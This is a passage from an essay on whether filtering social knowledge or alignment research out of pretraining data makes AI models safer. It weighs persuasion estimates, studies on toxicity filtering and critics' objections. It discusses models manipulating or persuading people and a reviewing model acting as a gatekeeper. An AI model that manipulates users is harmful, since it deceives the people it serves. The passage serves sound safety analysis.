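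### Is partial ignorance worth having?

Supporters don't need the removal to be complete. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge accepts that an AI that knew nothing would be safe but useless. He thinks developers are far from that extreme and could make a model much safer with little loss of usefulness. This is plausible for the small body of AI research he wants to remove, but much less clear for half of the web.

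Supporters can also point out that much knowledge about people can't be worked out from first principles. The axioms of arithmetic don't imply that people dislike losing £10 more than they enjoy finding it. However well it could reason, a model trained only on formal proofs would need some evidence about people to discover this. The argument weakens as the developer adds scientific papers, program code and instructions in English to the training data.

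A rough calculation shows how much an imperfect filter might achieve. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, every tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.83 points of persuasion. Rathi and Radford's token filter caused a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text. If a social filter worked as well, and persuasion depended only on social knowledge, the loss would be:

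1.83 × log₁₀(7,000) = 7.0 points

That is most of the 8.3-point effect that models had when simply told to be persuasive. Both assumptions are generous, because medicine has a more distinctive vocabulary than social life, and persuasion also depends on fluency and knowledge of other subjects. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, but it could still make manipulation harder.

Skladany argues that an imperfect ban is better than none. He suggests regulators could require documentation, inspect random samples of training data, and pay hackers to find banned material in finished models. This could work for research in two academic fields, but it's hard to imagine how an inspector would enforce a ban on everything that reveals how people think.

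Critics first object that the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Knowing that a frightened person wants reassurance helps both nurses and swindlers. Barez and colleagues rank the effect of particular training examples as the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many examples. They rank knowledge whose safety depends on context, and abilities that emerge when a model combines simpler ones, as the hardest. Persuasion belongs among the hardest because it combines language, reasoning and knowledge of the listener.

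Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can draw the right boundary around an open-ended concept. To remove Spiderman from an image generator, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him, but photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than Spiderman. Similarly, they say someone could work out the formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course.

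They therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast either. This is a strong objection to a general assistant without social knowledge. It's weaker against a formal-only reasoner, which is meant to be narrow, so its developer can accept losing nearly everything else if the mathematics survives. But the critics also argue that a model can infer missing knowledge from what it keeps, and this applies to a prover as well.

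### Would an ignorant model recognise manipulation?

Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge can create blind spots. For example, a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to avoid them when it writes code. Experiments with toxic language suggest this worry is reasonable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it.

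*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, an internet forum, to the pretraining data as an extreme example of toxic writing. The added text made the models more toxic before any steering. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity after pretraining, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on less. Knowledge of abuse apparently made the models easier to steer away from it.

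Manipulation is harder to recognise than abuse, because each sentence can look innocent on its own. Soroush Vosoughi, a computer scientist quoted by Dartmouth, says that spotting implicit manipulation requires social intelligence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers only limited reassurance, because its models only had to recognise medical questions. To refuse a manipulative request, a model would have to distinguish it from an honest request on the same subject.

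Even a prover that nobody can manipulate could help someone deceive others. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its voting software counts every valid ballot, but the formal definition of "valid" excludes postal ballots. The prover could write a correct proof, the checker would accept it, and the company could advertise its software as proven fair without mentioning the exclusion. A model that knew nothing about elections would have no basis for flagging the definition as a problem.

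A person or a general model would therefore have to review the request instead. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about filters, which can block pictures of Spiderman only if they have learned what he looks like. Using a general model would bring back the knowledge the developer had tried to remove. The developer could limit the risk by allowing that model only to accept or reject requests, which would leave it little room to persuade anyone.
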